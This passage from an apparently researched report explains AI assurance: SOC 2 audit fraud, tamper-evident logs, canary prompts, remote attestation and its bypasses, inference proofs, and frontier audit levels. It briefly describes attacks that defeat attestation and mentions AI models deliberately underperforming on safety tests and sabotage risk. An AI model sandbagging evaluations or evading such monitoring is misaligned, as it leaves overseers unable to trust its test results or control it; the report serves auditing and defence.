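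A civil lawsuit over the data breach at Mercor, the recruiting company affected by the LiteLLM attack, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants, Business Insider reported in April 2026 in an article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The complaint relies on what it calls a whistleblower's account of misconduct. At the time of that report, no court had decided whether the account was true. At least one other suit targets Mercor alone, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

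### The AICPA's alert to peer reviewers

Accounting firms in the United States undergo peer review, usually every three years, in which another accountant inspects a selection of their work. This is the main routine check on whether a SOC 2 auditor did the audit properly. But a reviewer who opened only one SOC 2 file couldn't see that the firm's other files were identical.

According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA told reviewers in a May 2026 alert to find out how a firm uses outside software, whether its timetables are realistic, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If something looks wrong, they may select several SOC 2 examinations, often about five, from different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes and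 tests.

If the firm did not follow professional standards, the reviewer will probably label the work "nonconforming". The firm then risks a poor peer review report and may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to check finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact review leaders before reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients. A separate programme sends specialists to check the reviewers' conclusions.

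Comparing five reports would very probably have exposed documents like those in the Delve leak. It will work less well against a firm that varies the wording, since a language model can reword a conclusion 500 times in a few minutes. Reviewers would then have to compare the underlying records, such as which 25 approvals the auditor selected and what each one showed, because these are much harder to fake convincingly.

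Peer review also doesn't cover people who never enroll in it. Pawlicki says that accountants who sign fraudulent reports without enrolling in peer review, and people who falsely claim to be licensed, are breaking state law. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver asks who would catch them when the audited company is private, since the AICPA, the state boards and the US Securities and Exchange Commission each cover only part of the problem.

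Oliver's comparison of SOC 2 examinations with financial audits is discouraging, because financial audits are supervised much more strictly and a bad auditor could still operate for years. The regulator of public-company auditors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits it inspected by the accounting firm BF Borgers. The Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged the firm with fabricating audit documents behind more than 1,500 filings.

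### Why a genuine report is still worth having

SOC 2 reports still have some use after the scandal. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible auditors who do the work properly. She offers no figures, and the AICPA has an interest in the answer, but nothing in the Delve case contradicts her. The leaked files came from one software vendor's customers, so they can't show how common the problem is.

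A genuine Type 2 report gives customers evidence they can't easily get otherwise, because the auditor has read confidential records, such as access requests and staff lists, that Pellmore would never show to each of its customers. One examination also replaces hundreds of separate ones. Auditors of financial statements rely on SOC reports too, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*, and would otherwise have to test many outside systems themselves.

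The examination can improve security even if no customer reads the report. To prepare for it, Pellmore has to name the person responsible for each control and keep records showing that the control worked. Engineers often find forgotten accounts while listing accounts for the auditor. A company also learns what to repair from the exceptions in a real audit, and might never find out if it bought a clean report instead.

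Signing deters false claims, though imperfectly. An accountant who signs a false opinion risks losing their licence, and a company that signs a false description gives an injured customer strong evidence in court. A company takes far less risk by writing "we take security seriously" on its website.

A SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is good evidence that a vendor runs ordinary security with some discipline, but poor evidence of protection against prompt injection, poisoned training data or the theft of weights by a state, because the auditor probably did not examine those risks. A buyer of an AI product needs both the SOC 2 report and a separate test of the model.

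### How to read a report

Suppose a law firm is considering buying Pellmore's assistant and receives the company's SOC 2 report, a document that vendors usually share under a confidentiality agreement. The report is 80 pages long, but the firm can learn most of what it needs in an hour.

| What to check | What Pellmore's report contains | What the law firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The live email service, under security and confidentiality | Ask about automatic sending, which Pellmore launched later |
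| Period | The year to 30 September | Ask for a signed letter about changes since then |
| Opinion and exceptions | A clean opinion, with 2 late removals of access in a sample of 25 | Ask how long the former employees kept access and whether they used it |
| Excluded subcontractors | The developer that hosts the main model | Get the developer's own report |
| The customer's duties | Customers must remove their own departing staff | Check that somebody at the law firm does this |
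| The auditor's standing | A firm with 12 employees | Check its licence and peer review, and how many reports it signs each year |
| Signs of a template | Two pages on how the recipient rule works | Nothing, as the text clearly describes Pellmore |

The exclusion of the developer matters most because customers' emails pass through the developer's machines, which the auditor never examined. Accountants call this exclusion the carve-out method. It is normal and honest, but a reader who skips the paragraph disclosing it will assume that the report covers the whole product. Pellmore should be able to show that it reads the developer's report every year and follows up on any exceptions.

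The scope in the description should also match the table of tests. In one of the leaked Delve reports, according to DeepDelver, the company claimed it had been examined on all five categories, but the auditor's tests covered only security. A buyer can catch this mismatch by checking which categories appear beside the controls. The same table will show whether anyone tested Pellmore's promise to delete prompts after 30 days. If deletion isn't among the controls, the report provides no evidence for the promise.

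Exceptions aren't necessarily a bad sign. A report with two minor exceptions and a sensible explanation shows that the auditor looked for problems and was willing to report them. A young company with 90 controls and no exceptions may be very well run, or its auditor may have been lenient. The sample sizes and the kinds of test help to tell which. If the auditor usually tested controls by talking to a manager, a clean result is weak evidence that they work.

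A buyer can check an auditor in the AICPA's public database, which gives a firm's peer review status and the date of its last review, as Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains. Plante Moran also suggests asking for the peer review report and for details of any relationship with a software vendor. A buyer can also compare the number of reports a firm signs with the size of its staff. If 12 employees sign 600 SOC 2 reports a year, each person produces about one a week, which leaves very little time for testing. For an ISO certificate, the equivalent check is whether a recognised national body has accredited the issuer for that standard.

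A template is easiest to spot where companies ought to differ. The description of Pellmore's network, for example, should make sense only for Pellmore. According to DeepDelver, the leaked reports used the same network security paragraphs for different cloud providers, changing only the provider's name. Other warning signs are a conclusion that doesn't fit its control, as with the insurance, and several controls that the auditor "could not test" because nothing had happened to trigger them. A large company that buys from many vendors can also compare several reports from the same auditor, as the AICPA now asks peer reviewers to do.

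The last check is to ask for one of the documents behind the report, such as the summary of the latest penetration test. DeepDelver writes that many large customers checked off the SOC 2 requirement without opening the company's report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment. The company had never had the penetration test done, and its risk assessment was a ready-made one from Delve. It lost several deals while trying to do the work properly.

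## Logs and cryptographic proof of what a system did

An auditor who samples 25 approvals assumes that nobody has edited the approval log and that it lists every approval. Both assumptions are risky because Pellmore's administrators run the machine that stores the log. Cryptography can expose later edits with very little computation, but it can't show that the log was complete to begin with, so an auditor has to test that separately.

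### Which logs bear on which claims

Every log entry needs a running number, the time, the account used, the person or program using it, and the outcome. The log should also include refused actions, because successes alone can't show that a control ever blocked anyone. If an AI agent acted, the entry should also name the employee who started the agent. The table lists the other fields each claim needs.

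| Claim | Further fields | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved people read the weights | File, purpose, approver, amount of data read, destination | Tracks employees' working habits, and gives a spy a list of people to bribe |
| Nobody tampered with training | Job number, old and new settings, hashes of the code and data, approver | Exposes research secrets, and dataset names may identify customers |
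| A named person approved the release | Hash of the released version, criteria, test results, exceptions, decision and reason | Ties an individual to a decision that may go wrong |
| The assistant did only what the user allowed | Exact model version for each request, version of the standing instructions, each tool call and its target, user's approval | The highest, because the targets alone reveal whom a customer writes to |
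| The vendor deleted customer data on time | Random record number, dates of receipt and deletion, each database and backup, any exception | Low without the text, though dates still show when a customer used the service |
| Monitoring stayed on | Old and new setting, who changed it and why, start and end of any gap | Low for customers, but a list of gaps helps an attacker |

Anyone who can switch off monitoring can usually switch off its log too. Before monitoring stops, the system should therefore send a record of the change to a machine that person doesn't control.

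Request logs are the most useful logs for investigating an AI product, but also the most dangerous to keep. At Together AI, which runs models for other companies, an AI coding agent put a credential in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download stored prompt samples from June and July, then tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Even keeping logs for security can violate a privacy promise. The Chinese developer MiniMax admitted in November 2026 that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from customers' requests, including some requests marked for zero data retention, and had automatically opened some of the addresses.

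A vendor can reduce the privacy risk of logging by leaving the text out of the log or letting the customer store it. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, an automated reviewer checks content for misuse while the customer controls the encrypted storage. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. Anthropic announced a similar scheme in September that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). These arrangements protect customers' data from the vendor, but they probably make it harder for an outside auditor to examine incidents across many customers.

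Replacing private text with its hash doesn't hide the text if it is easy to guess. Someone with a list of a million email addresses can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. The vendor should add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and keep that value outside the log. To delete an item, the vendor deletes both the text and the random value. The remaining hash reveals nothing useful, so the vendor can keep a permanent log without breaking a promise to delete.

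### A chain of four entries

Suppose Pellmore's head of security refuses a release and approves it three hours later, after a fix. Someone might later change the refusal to an approval to make the history look cleaner. A hash chain exposes the change because each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and, at four characters, much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Calculation | Original link | Link after someone edits entry 2 |
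|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, engineer submits version 3.3 | Hash of entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 09:20, head of security refuses it | Hash of 7c1e and entry 2 | b204 | 41c9 |
| 3. 11:45, engineer submits the fixed version | Hash of the previous link and entry 3 | 59da | 0d77 |
| 4. 12:10, head of security approves it | Hash of the previous link and entry 4 | e8f3 | a36b |

An auditor who wrote down e8f3 that afternoon doesn't need to keep a copy of the log. If the auditor recalculates the chain a year later and gets a36b instead, they know that somebody has changed the log.

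The chain gives no protection if Pellmore keeps every copy of the last link. An administrator could edit entry 2, recalculate the later links in a fraction of a second and present the new chain as the original. Pellmore therefore has to send the latest link regularly to someone it can't control, such as a customer or an auditor. If it does this once a day, an insider still has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

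### Merkle trees and public logs

A hash chain is awkward when a customer wants to check a single entry. To connect the first of a million entries to the latest link, the customer would have to recalculate the whole chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four entries, with A to D as the hashes of the individual entries, it looks like this:

```
              root = hash(AB + CD)
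             /                    \
    AB = hash(A + B)        CD = hash(C + D)
       /       \               /       \
      A         B             C         D
   entry 1   entry 2       entry 3   entry 4
```

Pellmore publishes only the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, it gives the customer the entry and two hashes, A and CD. The customer:

1. hashes entry 2 to get B
2. hashes A and B together to get AB
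3. hashes AB and CD together and compares the result with the published root.

The customer never sees the other three entries. If Pellmore had changed the refusal, B would differ, and so would the root.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common 32-byte hash. A billion entries would need 30 hashes.

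A transparency log is a Merkle tree whose operator publishes a signed root at regular intervals. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates. With only a handful of hashes, the operator can prove that an entry is present or that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. A dishonest operator might still show one root to the auditor and another to customers. To catch this, outsiders have to compare the roots they received or rely on independent witnesses, who sign each root only after checking that it extends the last one.

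These methods prove that nobody altered an entry after a certain time, but not that the entry was true when it was written. If a colleague approved something with a login borrowed from the head of security, the log will attribute the approval to the head of security, and the entry will still pass verification. If an administrator copied a mailbox through a route that writes no log entry, every hash will still match because the log never recorded the copying.

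### Finding events that nobody logged

An auditor can test whether a log is complete by planting events. For example, the auditor could have an employee request a mailbox they aren't allowed to open, without telling the people who run the log when this will happen, and then check that the log records the refusal. If 60 such attempts across the year all appear, the log probably misses fewer than 5% of similar events, though the test covers only the routes the auditor tried.

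An auditor can also compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps. For example, the developer that hosts Pellmore's model bills it for each request. If the November bill covers 1,204,000 requests and Pellmore's log contains 1,198,500, Pellmore has to explain the difference of 5,500. The auditor can also compare logged access to the weights with network traffic, training jobs with electricity or chip use, and late-night log entries with door records. These comparisons are weak evidence if the same administrator can edit both records.

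If log entries are numbered in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that entries are missing. The system can also write a routine entry every minute, so that an hour without entries means logging stopped rather than that nothing happened.

Outsiders can plant events too. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake access key for an empty Amazon cloud account. When someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. Such planted secrets are called canaries.

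At least three providers showed signs of a breach, according to the Chinese version of the same article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). All three learned of it only when the researchers told them, so none had detected it from any logs they kept. At one provider, thieves took every prompt the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tested some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero data retention.

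OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models). OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that some of these withdrawals were precautionary and that it will run such checks continually. This is some of the best evidence gathered on retention promises, because the providers didn't choose the test. But a canary key reveals retention only if someone uses it, so a provider that kept every prompt for two years and never used the keys would pass.

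NVIDIA has described the same trick for stolen weights. Loading some model files runs code inside them, so a developer can include code that sends an alert. A careful thief would load the file on a machine with no internet connection, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence here too.

### How remote attestation works

A log describes what software has already done. Remote attestation lets a customer check which software a server is running before sending it any data. The server needs a chip that supports confidential computing, which shields data even from the server's owner.

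1. **Measure the software.** As the server starts, it hashes each program before running it and stores the results where later programs can't rewrite them. The combined hash is called the measurement.
2. **Sign the measurement.** The chip signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The signed statement also includes a random number from the customer, so that the server can't reuse an old statement, and a public key for encrypting messages to the measured software.
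3. **Compare it with published code.** The customer's device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and looks for the measurement on a public list of approved software.
4. **Send the data.** If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt with the server's public key. If not, it should refuse to send anything.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, is the best-known service of this kind. In its 2024 launch text, quoted on ComputerBase, Apple promised that it would publish the software image of every production version and that users' devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software. The device makes this check each time it sends data, so customers don't have to trust that an Apple employee followed a policy.

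Apple originally ran PCC only on its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions: an append-only ledger, kept by Apple, of all the Google hardware in the service, and attestation that depends on at least two separate suppliers for any component that could leak user data if compromised. One dishonest or careless supplier therefore shouldn't be enough to fake the attestation. Apple also wrote that the Google version would get the full set of protections only gradually, over the summer.

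An attestation covers a single moment, much like a Type 1 audit report. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that providers can keep signed attestations in a public log, so that auditors can check what software ran on any past day. A complete series of attestations is better evidence than a sample of 25 approvals, as long as the provider can't leave out servers that would fail.

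### Attestation at other AI companies

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. The service processes prompts and answers on isolated hardware, and customers can verify that hardware's security, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic has published a white paper on a similar design. Smaller providers, including Phala and NEAR AI, already sell attested services.

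Cohere launched a confidential version of its Model Vault in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the complete serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Without the code, a customer can confirm that Cohere is running the same program as last week but can't tell whether that program saves prompts.

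Instead of relying on one company's promise, customers of these services have to trust several other things, starting with the chip maker, which could make a flawed chip or lose control of its signing keys. Sometimes they have to trust more than one chip maker. Google's first confidential version of its own AI chip relies on an AMD processor, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, so its users have to trust both companies.

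The build process matters because chips measure finished programs, not source code. A company could publish harmless code and run a program built from something else. To rule this out, an outsider has to build the published code and get the same hash as the running program. Somebody also has to set up the machines and their keys honestly, and checking that takes ordinary auditing. Ernst & Young examined the system that prepares PCC machines for service over the year to 30 April 2026, according to the report Apple (2026) published.

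A server can correctly attest that it is running the published code even if that code has a serious flaw. Publishing the code lets security researchers look for such flaws, and one researcher earned $150,000 for finding a weakness in PCC, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The user's device also needs scrutiny, because its software accepts or rejects the server. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first independent analysis of how the software on the phone handles PCC.

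### How attested services have failed

Researchers have found ways to bypass the hardware protections. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack on Intel's and AMD's technology that requires control of the server and a device attached to its memory. A dishonest data-centre employee might have both, unlike a remote attacker, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such employees.

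Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found another weakness, which lets an attacker divert an attested connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the customer noticing. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp is among the affected systems. In these systems, step 4 guarantees less than it seems to, because the customer has checked the software but not which machine will receive the data.

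The failures in the autumn of 2026 were more ordinary. Phala, which sells only attested services, was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. Miller argues the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

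NEAR AI's problem is harder to excuse, because the flaw was in software inside the protected machine. NEAR AI (2026) acknowledged that on 8 November an intruder could have watched customers' requests, including those in confidential mode. The attestation would probably still have matched, because the server was running the approved software, which contained the flaw. The intruder also obtained account details for about 100 users, and two customers' access keys appeared in logs.

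Public code hadn't been enough, because too few qualified people were reading it. In August teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had warned that some of NEAR AI's control functions required no password, but missed the two steps that turned this weakness into a break-in. At another service, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that could let an insider read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these smaller services share.

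These cases don't show that attested services are less secure than others. Attested services carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, and publishing a service's code makes its flaws easier to find. A Pellmore customer should still ask whether the device refuses to send data when a check fails, whether it rejects servers in developer mode, and who has read the code. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Kang (2026) proposes also proving mathematically that the serving software can't retain data. Attestation could complement this proof by showing that the proven software is the software in use.

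### Proofs about a model's calculations

Other methods check the calculation instead of the machine. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then supply a proof that those weights, applied to that prompt, gave that result. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights. Pellmore could use this to check that its supplier hasn't secretly substituted a cheaper model. The proof wouldn't show whether the supplier retains prompts, since a supplier can calculate an answer correctly and still keep a copy of the prompt.

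These proofs used to be very slow, though estimates of how slow differ widely. *DiFR* (2025) lists the 2024 system zkLLM as taking 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. It also repeats an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which assumes a separate pass for each token. The per-token figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that one 803-second pass covered about 2,000 tokens, in which case the same answer would take about 13 minutes.

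*Sable* is far faster, partly because it uses a newer graphics chip. On Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, it takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. That is 15 to 24 milliseconds per token, or 31 to 48 seconds for 2,000 tokens. *Sable* isn't zero-knowledge yet, so a developer with secret weights couldn't safely give its proofs to customers. Another system, FlashProve, is zero-knowledge and has proved a much larger model at 0.56 trillionths of a second for each parameter that a token uses.

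Progress on these proofs is uneven. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proof times of 104 to 526 seconds for three versions of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. The tests used only 16 tokens of text and ran on ordinary processors. *NanoZK* (2026), also tested on small models, produces proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer, but proving one kind of part takes about 6.3 seconds.

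Spot checks take much less time than proving the whole calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider puts the intermediate numbers from a model's calculation into a Merkle tree and later reveals only those along a path through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took about 12, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's calculation. However, the spot-check proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. Each check also covers only part of the calculation, so a customer may need several to catch a small deviation.

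Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to prove its share of the work for 512 tokens, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, proving a training run of 10 trillion tokens on one machine would take about 80,000 years, so the method could only support spot checks. Even a complete proof of training wouldn't show that the data was clean.

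Attestation can also make a safety test checkable. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), protected hardware runs an auditor's test on a developer's model and signs the result, keeping the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. The prototype ran slowly on an ordinary processor and needed a compressed model. The researchers expect an overhead of perhaps five times on suitable graphics chips, but they didn't measure it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running all of a large model's training or answering in protected hardware as impractical. Apple's service on Nvidia chips is a strong counterexample for answering, though not for training.

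| Method | Overhead | Use on large models today |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree log | 20 hashes to prove one entry in a million | Yes, at any model size |
| Attested answering | Depends on the hardware and service | Yes, in commercial use |
| *Attestable Audits* | Perhaps five times on graphics chips, an estimate | Feasible, but not yet routine |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, on 7 billion parameters | Promising for spot checks |
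| *Sable* | 15 to 24 milliseconds a token, on 32 billion parameters | Selected answers, if the weights aren't secret |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Up to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, plus the commitment | No, beyond small samples |

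## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

Cryptographic proof can show which program a server ran, but it can't show why a manager approved a release or who objected. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the testing then took place without adequate security checks. An auditor with access to release decisions might have discovered this before the break-in.

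### What a frontier audit examines

Brundage and colleagues proposed such an audit in January 2026. In their definition, outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously check whether a frontier developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its work meets the relevant standards. The auditor therefore verifies particular statements, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and also judges the company's practices against the law, industry practice and the company's own policies. A company that truthfully describes a weak policy would do well on verification but still do badly when the auditor judges its practices.

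The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- **Misuse.** People use the model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or other crimes.
- **Unintended behaviour.** The system does harm that nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security.** Somebody steals weights, research or customer data, or sabotages a model.
- **Social effects.** Users become dependent on a chatbot, for example, or it helps someone to harm themselves.

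A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate mainly covers the third category, and only for the services it names. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of everything else.

They describe several ways this happens. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests only the best-known model misses the others. Settings also change after a test, as when an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm inside an agent that makes hundreds of calls to other software. A developer may also guard its public service well but leave its training machines exposed, so a thief can take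 the weights and run them without the safeguards the auditor examined.

The auditor therefore also has to examine computing hardware and decision-making. If a developer's chips did far more computation than its known models required, somebody may have trained or run a model that the auditor hasn't seen. Records of decisions help the auditor judge how much to trust the other documents, since a safety report is less credible if its writer would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

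The proposal applies to companies that develop general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best available and keep the weights private. It doesn't cover Pellmore, which only rents a model. But an audit of Pellmore would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model's developer. The carve-out in Pellmore's SOC 2 report leaves the same gap.

### Four levels of confidence

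Because audits differ greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whereas RAND's security levels measure how strong a company's defences are. An auditor working at AAL-3 could therefore conclude with great confidence that a company's security is very poor.

| Level and duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Resistance to deception | Ready by (estimate from January 2026) |
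|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Almost none | Already possible |
| AAL-2, several months or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; full safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Catches carelessness and selective reporting, but not skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
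| AAL-3, several years | Everything, including weights, training data and records of chip use; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Catches most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, continuous | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident records throughout, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | Nobody has an evasion method or a way to break well-studied cryptography that the designers don't know about | Built to catch deliberate deception by well-funded cheats | Possibly late 2027 |

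AAL-1 is weak enough that it wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and uses the company's documents to decide where to look. AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control. Auditors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

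They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, because AAL-2 first required standard methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and said both dates in the table depended on large investments starting soon.

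Even so, the dates for the top two levels look optimistic. AAL-3 calls for cryptographic records of training, but proving a large training run in full is far beyond current methods. AAL-4 relies on remote attestation, which researchers have bypassed in several ways. Auditors could use signed logs and spot checks instead, but they would have to take more on trust than the definitions allow.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top levels several million dollars a year. A million dollars is a little over 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so price alone is a poor reason for a leading developer to refuse an AAL-2 audit. Companies probably worry more about the staff time and the exposure of secrets.

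### One claim checked at two levels

Suppose the developer that hosts Pellmore's main model announces, "We tested this model's hacking ability before release, and it stayed below the limit in our safety framework." The framework requires a new test after any major change. The developer ran the test on 3 March, gave the model a tool for running code on 10 March, and released it on 12 March without testing again.

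| Part of the claim | Auditor at AAL-1 | Auditor at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | Reads a summary and a written statement from the company | Reads a sample of the test logs and repeats some of the tests |
| The model stayed below the limit | Runs its own private hacking tests for three weeks | Attacks the model for longer, and looks for signs that it underperformed on purpose |
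| The developer tested the version it sells | Mostly takes the company's word | Compares the two versions' statistical signatures, settings and tools |
| Staff followed the framework | Asks senior staff how releases work | Reads the checklist and decision record for this release, and interviews people in several teams |

The AAL-1 auditor might still catch the problem, because it tests the released model with the new tool attached. But if its testers aren't skilful enough to bring out the extra hacking ability, it will truthfully report that in three weeks it found no evidence of a dangerous capability, and it will never learn about the missing test. The AAL-2 auditor would see 3 March in the test log and 10 March in the record of changes, and could report that the developer broke its own rule even if the model was harmless.

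An AAL-2 auditor could still miss a more capable model running on undisclosed machines. An auditor would need the full account of chip use that comes with AAL-3 to find it.

Either conclusion would also go out of date quickly. If the developer connects another tool in May, the March audit no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one changes. They suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and using software to monitor the public service continuously.

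### What outside assessors have done so far

By the end of 2025, no developer had gone through a complete audit of this kind. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary customer's access. These evaluations were voluntary, involved only a few developers, and usually produced a single assessment that nobody updated when the company changed its system. System cards often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names.

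The table lists the best-known assessments from 2025 and two from 2026 mentioned earlier in connection with prompt injection and weight theft.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models from leading developers before release | Early access, in some cases with the model's written reasoning and internal documents | Accounts of the testing; developers fixed some of the problems before release |
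| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work | The report and some non-public information | A published review |
| Outside reviewers | OpenAI's safety work before it released the weights of gpt-oss | OpenAI's account of its methods and results | A description of the review |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other's models | Models already on the market | Results from both companies |
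| Gray Swan, 2026 | Claude models' resistance to prompt injection | The models, with injection filters on and off | Figures in Anthropic's own system card |
| RAND, 2026 | Weight security at OpenAI and Anthropic | No access to internal systems, according to Anthropic | A newspaper's account from two unnamed people |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits. It covered one report about one kind of risk, so it provides little evidence about Anthropic's other models or whether someone could steal the model weights. The government institutes probably had the best access. The fixes made before release are good evidence that outside testing can improve a product, but the institutes mostly tested models and paid far less attention to how companies make decisions.

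The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other were unusual because a competitor has both the skill and the motive to find faults. But each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its own models, which may have encouraged politeness, so a customer shouldn't treat either as an independent auditor of the other.

Developers have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check the text for secrets, because it had given METR sensitive information. However, a right to approve the whole text also lets the company object to the conclusion, which a right to remove secrets would not. Readers can't tell how often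 such a right has kept a report from being published.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and an association of evaluators has written a standard called AEF-1. The standard requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on the result, and says that assessors should choose their own methods. Customers can check whether an assessment says who could change or block it. If it doesn't, the safest assumption is that the developer could.

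Reviews of whether a company followed its own safety framework are rarer than tests of models. In versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review would be narrow but useful, because an auditor can compare a rule with dated release records without settling how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews of risk reports, but these are no substitute because the reviewers judge the company's argument about danger rather than whether staff followed the rules.

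### The White House accord of September 2026

Outside audits became a public promise on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both run other developers' models in their data centres.

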